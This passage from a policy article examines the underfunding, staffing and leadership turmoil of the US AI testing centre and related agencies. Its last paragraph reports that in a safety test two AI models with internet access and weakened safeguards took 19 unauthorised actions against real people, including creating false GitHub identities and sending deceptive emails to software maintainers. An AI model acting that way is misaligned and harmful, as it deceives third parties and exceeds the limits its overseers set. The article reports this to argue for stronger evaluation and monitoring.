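Voluntary testing and legal duties will achieve little if the agencies lack people who understand the models. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. That is less than the companies it tests spend on a single training run. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, the budget pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

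The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April it lost its director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, which suggests that at least one developer wants its evaluator to be competent.

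In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. A White House official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move may bring the centre more influence and money, but critics told the Associated Press that it could also make the centre's findings easier to alter or suppress.

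CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and the order gave it more to do, including helping rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools. The order also called for hiring more cybersecurity specialists across government. That will be difficult while AI companies pay several times a federal salary. Burns had also given up shares in Anthropic and moved across the country for a job that lasted less than a week.

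A larger budget doesn't prevent mistakes. In July, AISI gave two models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to test their hacking ability. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating false identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails to software maintainers. AISI traced these actions to a few connected behaviours and is now building stricter network controls and real-time monitoring. In October 2026, US agencies issued guidance on securing the environments where developers train and test AI models. Government laboratories need to follow it as closely as companies do, since they test the same models, often with the safeguards off.
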